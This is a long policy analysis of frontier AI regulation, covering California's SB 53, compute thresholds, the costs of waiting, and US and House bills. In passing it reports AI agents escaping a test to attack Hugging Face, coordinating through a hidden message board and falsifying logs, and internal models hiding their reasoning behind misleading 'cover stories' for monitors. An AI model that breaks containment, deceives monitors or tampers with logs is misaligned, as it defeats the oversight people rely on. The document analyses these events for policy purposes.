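| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
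| Warn a suitable authority, such as the police, of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

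The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The developer decides what to say on each topic, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a previously voluntary commitment some legal force, but not much. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, only the state's attorney general can sue, and a company that finds its framework inconvenient can publish a looser one with an explanation.

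SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

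The provision for revising the law is modest. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the Legislature can change them. The July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The law has no expiry date, and the yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the size of the penalties or the content of the frameworks. Officials can let companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if it is at least substantially equivalent, but they cannot tighten the state's own standard.

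### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its incident reporting failed in its first major case that summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

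Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law has four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, at minimum an injury to a person. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

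The law's text is less clear than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to make agents deceive the company. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had hidden their activity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reported that the agents had falsified parts of their logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost relatively little is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe.

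A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is partly reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm an agency with a small staff. But an escaped model is not trivial, and extra reports would take little work to collect because SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until somebody has investigated it, so a law meant to produce that information should not make it a condition for reporting.

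Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. The public learned five days later that they were OpenAI's, because OpenAI chose to say so. OpenAI also let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they agreed to look only at an 18-day period and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so their laws have the same gap.

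It is hard to say how well the rest of the law is working. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". California responded quickly, but outside the law's own review clause. On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and on October 27 the Assembly held a hearing on SB 53's results. On November 18, the state published recommendations, with Hadfield among the advisers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is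 getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them: state safety standards, compulsory independent testing during and after training, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Adaptive rules would turn a disclosure law into a strict one, but they still need legislation. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would therefore apply from January 2028, about 17 months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

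### How a compute threshold goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a capability needs C operations today and training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years it needs C / g^t. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations now, which is SB 53's threshold, and efficiency triples every year. In two years the same capability would need 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so a developer could build it with a ninth of the computation set by the threshold.

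Tripling each year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the yearly improvement could be anywhere from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

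| Assumed progress | Gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Triples in efficiency every year | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

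The estimate is about how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than it suggests. It also leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Both can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

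At the August hearing, whose transcript CalMatters published, Anthropic employee Kyla Guru said that one of the models involved in the company's own break-ins was not a frontier model, and asked whether California should lower its threshold for frontier models.

A legislature could lower a threshold of 10^26 operations automatically, dividing it by three each year. After five years it would stand at about 4 × 10^23 operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The rule would then cover many companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Even a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the best, because the largest developers use more computation each year. If their training runs grow fourfold annually, a frontier model trained with 10^26 operations will, two years later, have used a sixteenth of the computation of the newest frontier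 models.

Legislators therefore have to decide whether to lower the threshold to keep covering the same dangerous capability or raise it to keep covering only the leading developers. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which points towards raising the threshold, the opposite of what Guru suggested. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models behind the frontier might one day need their own legislation.

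### Regulating by capability or by company

One alternative is to regulate models according to what they can do. A rule could apply to any model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help, whatever its size. Such a rule targets the danger itself, and cheaper training doesn't make it obsolete. But somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies. A developer may not know until training is well under way, tests go out of date as models improve, and a company that would rather not be regulated has a reason to test badly. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment, because a company gains by doing a poor assessment or none unless the law sets minimum standards for it.

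SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Legislators keep basing definitions on computation because a count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, while a capability test meets them badly.

The other alternative is to regulate the company. Once a developer passes some size, measured by revenue or by spending on AI research, its duties cover everything it builds, including small models and models it never releases. Such a rule would have covered Anthropic's smaller model. Company size is easy to check from accounts. But a small group that builds something dangerous cheaply would not be covered, and revenue is a poor measure of the size of a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

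SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only when a developer exceeds thresholds for both computation and company size. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a dangerous model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties for that model. A start-up with no revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish a safety framework, and the section on penalties names only large developers. Legislators could close both gaps by making either threshold sufficient for the full duties, but the law would then cover more companies. A better arrangement might use computation or spending to decide which developers have to run tests, and use the results to decide their other duties. That would keep the first step simple and reserve the heavier duties for models that prove dangerous.

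### Reviews that change nothing

The main objection to adaptive rules is that regulators often fail to adapt them. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The EPA set a limit for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1978 and kept it for 30 years, while researchers found harm to children at lower and lower exposures. It cut the limit to a tenth of that level in 2008, after campaigners sued and a court set a deadline. Removing lead from petrol had protected most people in the meantime, but families living near smelters depended on the limit.

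The Clean Air Act, much like the Montreal Protocol, had a review date, a scientific committee and a named agency, so these features were not enough on their own. One difference is that chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and could profit from a faster phase-out, whereas a lower lead limit only cost the smelters money. A frontier developer asked to delay a model has no substitute to sell, but it may still want tighter rules for other reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped.

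Regular reviews also make capture by industry more likely, because companies can lobby in every round while public attention rises and falls with scandals. After lobbying, legislators weakened SB 53 even before its first review. Some supporters of light rules were content with the result. Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws* praised SB 53 for avoiding sweeping mandates, but noted critics' fear that compliance could become a box-ticking exercise or favour large firms.

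Legislators can make a review harder to ignore by letting outsiders sue over a missed deadline, which eventually got the EPA to act, or by having the experts' recommendation take effect on a set date unless the legislature votes it down. Under the second method, inaction favours the experts instead of whoever prefers the existing rule. SB 53 has neither provision. The Department of Technology will send its first recommendations to the Legislature by January 2027, and if legislators don't act on them, the threshold stays at 10^26.

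## Why do others want strict rules now?

Supporters of strict rules want binding duties in place before anyone is hurt. An adaptive rule protects people only if officials have time to revise it after they learn of a danger, and supporters of strict rules doubt that officials will have that time with frontier AI. They argue that some harms are permanent and that AI improves faster than legislatures can act. They also expect any company that is careful alone to lose business to its competitors.

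### Harm that nobody can undo

Product safety law mostly works after an accident. A court awards compensation, the manufacturer fixes the fault and later customers are safer. Some of the harms people fear from frontier AI don't fit this pattern. An engineered virus would keep spreading after the police caught its maker. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people will copy them and no recall can retrieve every copy. And if humans permanently lost control of a highly capable model, no court or legislature could correct the mistake.

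The demand to act before such harm occurs is usually called the precautionary principle. Governments endorsed a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. The strong version, which Thierer attacks, requires developers to prove that an invention is harmless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version can forbid every option, because regulation has risks of its own. For example, a regulator that delays a vaccine to be safe leaves people exposed to the disease.

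Supporters of strict AI rules need only argue that regulating too little is a worse mistake than regulating too much. A government that requires licenses for AI models needlessly can repeal the rule after losing some years of benefits, but it can't reverse an epidemic that a model helped cause. However, some losses from delay are permanent too, such as the deaths of people a new drug would have saved. The argument therefore depends on how large the harm would be, as well as whether it is permanent.

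### What it costs to wait

To see when precaution is worthwhile, suppose that a strict rule prevents a harm completely but loses society 10 units, mostly through delayed products. The risk has a 0.2 probability of being real, and if it is real, the loss without the rule is 100 units. If a government acts now, society loses 10 units whether or not the risk is real.

A government that waits will learn whether the risk is real. If it isn't, the government adopts no rule and pays nothing. If it is, the government adopts the rule after all and pays 10, but with probability q the harm arrives first and costs another 100. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

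0.2 × (100q + 10) = 20q + 2

Waiting is cheaper than acting when 20q + 2 is less than 10, that is, when q is below 0.4. If the harm would cost 1,000, the expected cost of waiting rises to 200q + 2 and the limit falls to 0.04. In general, if the rule costs C, the risk is real with probability p and the harm costs H, waiting is cheaper when q is below C(1 − p) / (pH). The table gives this limit for a rule that costs 10.

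| Probability that the risk is real | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No limit: waiting always wins | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Two people can accept the same arithmetic and disagree about licensing because they would put frontier AI in different cells.

The value of q depends on how long the government takes to respond. Suppose that once the evidence is clear, a new law takes 17 months to come into force, as it might in California, and that, if the risk is real, disasters happen at a constant average rate of one every T months. Then q = 1 − e^(−17/T), which is below 0.4 only if T is more than about 33 months, and below 0.04 only if T is more than about 35 years.

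The calculation leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that the rule would stop every disaster that arrives early. If the rule would stop only half of them, the limits double to 0.8 and 0.08, and waiting looks better.

It also assumes that waiting will show whether the risk is real. Suppose that q is 0.2 and the harm is 100, but that in a quarter of the remaining cases tests wrongly clear a dangerous model and the harm follows. If the risk is real, the total chance of harm is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and waiting no longer has any advantage. Misleading evidence can also lead a government to adopt a rule against a danger that doesn't exist, even after waiting.

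Acting early has a lower expected cost if officials can repeal the rule later. Suppose the rule costs 4 before the evidence comes in and 6 afterwards, and the government repeals it if the risk turns out not to be real. The expected cost of acting early is then 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 instead of 10, and the limit on q falls from 0.4 to 0.2. People usually propose reviews and expiry dates as protection against bad rules, but when they work, they are also a reason to regulate sooner.

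If someone counts human extinction as an enormous loss, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any rule meant to prevent it. The same reasoning would justify the opposite rule if someone else could describe an unlikely way that regulation could lead to extinction. These calculations are useful only if people have some evidence about the probabilities.

### AI's pace and the law's

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year and 26-fold in 17 months. The best models could manage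 about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take on its tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. That makes some of the early growth less impressive, but matters little for models with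 horizons well past 30 minutes.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that performance on real work was about 18 months behind the projections, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

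METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. When models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

So the time horizon is a poor guide to when AI could run a company or a research programme. It is probably a better guide for hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked, and automatic checking makes a skill easy to train.

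Forecasters have mostly underestimated this progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

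The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

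Not all forecasts underestimated progress, though. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later revised that to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society absorbs AI slowly, so Todd's scoring is stronger evidence about what models can do than about how much harm or good they will do.

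The pace may now be increasing because AI helps to build AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In response, it forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather keep it than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. If the forecast is right, such a system will arrive before a California bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 takes effect.

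### Being careful alone

A company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If it holds back a finished model for 3.6 months of extra testing, rivals on METR's trend can offer models that handle tasks twice as long by the time it finishes, and customers and investors may not wait. An executive could therefore want to slow down but be unwilling to go first. A law that delayed every developer by the same amount would remove most of this disadvantage, at least among companies under that law.

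Voluntary commitments don't solve the problem, because the company judges whether it has met its own conditions. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research "dramatically accelerated" by AI, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) used the public findings of a METR study to conclude in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, and no outside body can settle the disagreement. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

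Some employees of the leading companies have similar worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cites more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit before safety.

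Mills' sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the share of employees who agree with them. But these sources have seen models that outsiders have not, and they have little financial reason to exaggerate, since a halt would presumably lower their employers' value.

The companies dispute the suggestion that they won't hold back. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. These statements and OpenAI's pause on some of its Astra work show that competition doesn't rule out caution, but not that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals kept going.

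### Waiting for evidence

Opponents of strict rules often say that governments should wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may appear suddenly and leave them unprepared. The report doesn't recommend either course.

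*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the demand for evidence. It argues that the evidence is biased because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to serve as evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes.

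Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation that turned out to be necessary. They cite a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The example is a fair warning about the motives behind such calls, but tobacco was in fact dangerous, and examples of false alarms would instead suggest that waiting for evidence can be right.

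Their solution distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which covers how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient would be substantive regulation, and requiring a label would be process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that the less governments know, the more they need process rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

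This is a strong argument against doing nothing but a weaker one for strict rules, because most of the 15 measures are forms of disclosure, which is compatible with light-touch regulation. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and supported incident reporting.

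The argument is stronger where voluntary disclosure has failed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is plausible and even responsible. But as a result, legislators who wait for evidence may not see evidence that already exists.

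Evidence also becomes less reliable if models can detect when they are being watched. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning, which lets a monitor catch bad intentions. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitor. A clean test result would then be weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, and the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model in the calculation above would rise.

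Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of that kind. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. They have a point about precision, since nobody can defend an estimate of 0.2 over one of 0.1. But a government that waits is still betting that the danger is small or slow, even if it never estimates the risk.

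### From licences to a ban

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed early proposal for strict rules. It was written by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They thought companies' own standards were a useful start but probably not enough.

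Under their proposal, experts would first write safety standards, and developers would register their models and report on them. A government authority could then fine companies that broke the standards. For the riskiest models, the government might require a licence before release, as it does for new medicines, and possibly another before training. A training licence could require a company to protect its model from theft and assess the risks before training began.

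Anderljung and colleagues defended licences for development on the grounds that developers often use models internally before releasing them. They compared this with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before testing. The argument looks stronger now than in 2023, because a licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

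The proposal was more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It reserved licensing for cases where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. It also acknowledged that regulation could become rigid, fall under industry's influence or strengthen established companies.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have put some of these ideas into law, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or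 imminent threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to the bill's method. Newsom wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. The recommendations California published in November 2026, after the break-ins, would restore much of the bill.

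On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much more drastic statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates.

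The statement reverses the usual burden of proof, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does, but only for superintelligence. It leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how an inspector would recognise superintelligence before someone had built it. A short statement can omit these details, but the bill planned by Sanders and Casar would need to include them, as would the proposals for agreed international limits.

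### Wrong targets, concentrated power and enforcement

Newsom's complaint about targets was partly right. At least one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was too small to count as a frontier model under California law. That is a stronger reason to cover more models, or to add tests of what they can do, than to drop binding rules. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules because a mistake only makes some companies file unnecessary paperwork. They accept that a rule that can block a model needs a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can change. A badly chosen threshold therefore does much more damage in a licensing law than in a disclosure law.

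Strict rules could also concentrate power. An agency that can refuse a licence can favour a politically friendly company or punish a critic, and companies that already hold licences gain when a competitor is refused one. The danger is greater if the rules restrict only release. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use, which would leave the most capable tools with the few companies that built them. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

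Supporters reply that power is already concentrated, and that companies make these decisions with little outside control. Anderljung and colleagues suggest financial help for small developers, independent experts, and a waiting period before a regulator may work for a company it has regulated. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help. These safeguards reduce the danger without removing it, and they work better where courts can overrule the government.

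Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Large training runs need big data centres, which inspectors can find, and governments already inspect laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But developers need less computation each year to build an equally capable model, so the number of places to watch will grow. A national law also can't stop a developer abroad.

A licensing agency would also need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of tests for this, and models that hide their reasoning have made the task harder. Without such tests, the agency would have to either refuse almost every advanced model, which amounts to a ban, or approve models largely on the developer's word. Supporters of a prohibition are willing to see almost every advanced model refused. People who want licensing as a compromise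 need the tests to improve quickly, and may have to require developers to pay for that work before a licence can be good evidence that a model is safe.

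## How have American and European policies worked so far?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed a law requiring a licence for frontier models, so nobody can yet judge licensing by its results. Their records allow a rough comparison between voluntary arrangements, which the US government has preferred since January 2025, and binding duties, which the EU has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The comparison is rough because American officials have intervened more than one would expect from US statutes, and European officials could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

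### Washington's approach

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so developers no longer had to report to the federal government on their largest training runs. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommended more than 90 actions. Most aimed to remove obstacles. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centres, look for rules to repeal and consider a state's AI laws before giving it certain federal money.

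The plan also called for safety measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Federally funded laboratories were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan propose as a defence against biological attack. But the plan created no new duty for developers.

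Some states imposed duties through their own AI laws, and the Trump administration tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so Trump issued an executive order that December. The order set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband grants. Because a president can't override state laws by executive order, it also called for a bill to do so. The bill was meant to create a "uniform Federal policy framework for AI" but leave state child safety laws in place, according to EducationCounsel (2025), an education consultancy.

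The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, Congress would preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" under the recommendations but leave general laws on fraud and consumer protection in place. States would lose the power to regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

The order did not stop states from regulating frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers. Illinois legislators passed theirs months after Trump signed the order. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding had failed and that the ones that passed mirrored what the industry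 was already doing. Pressure from Washington may have contributed to those failures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 while Biden was president.

US federal policy became less light-touch during 2026. In June, Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit models for review before release, though it is voluntary on paper. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December this task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before each release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current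 approach".

Trump's language changed too. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

The United States is a poor example of what happens when a government leaves developers alone. It has few federal rules written for frontier AI, but its officials review models, set deadlines and have been involved in at least one takedown. Developers bear some of the burdens of regulation without the protections of a statute. The public also gets less than it might from a statute, because the current president or a successor can end the arrangement at any time.

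### What the House bills would do

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by September 17. Narrow bills could win easy agreement in Congress. For example, the House Science Committee approved one on the security of AI systems by 29 votes to 0. The difficult questions were how much power to give the federal government over frontier developers and how much to take from the states.

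In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. In return, large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, would have had to publish safety frameworks and be audited every six months by a government-licensed organisation. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

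Under the draft, the ban on state laws and the audit duty would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. This is cleverer than an ordinary sunset clause, which a rule's opponents can wait out, because companies that wanted to keep the ban would have needed a new law at the same time as people who wanted to keep the audits.

The exchange drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling.

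The draft would have overridden more than state laws on catastrophic risk. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) confirmed that it would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. State laws on the use of AI after release would have survived. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

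In July the sponsors moved in that direction with a new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The printed text has "10✖26", which would be 260.) The bill divides developers into three groups, with added duties for each successive group.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the threshold | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
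| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

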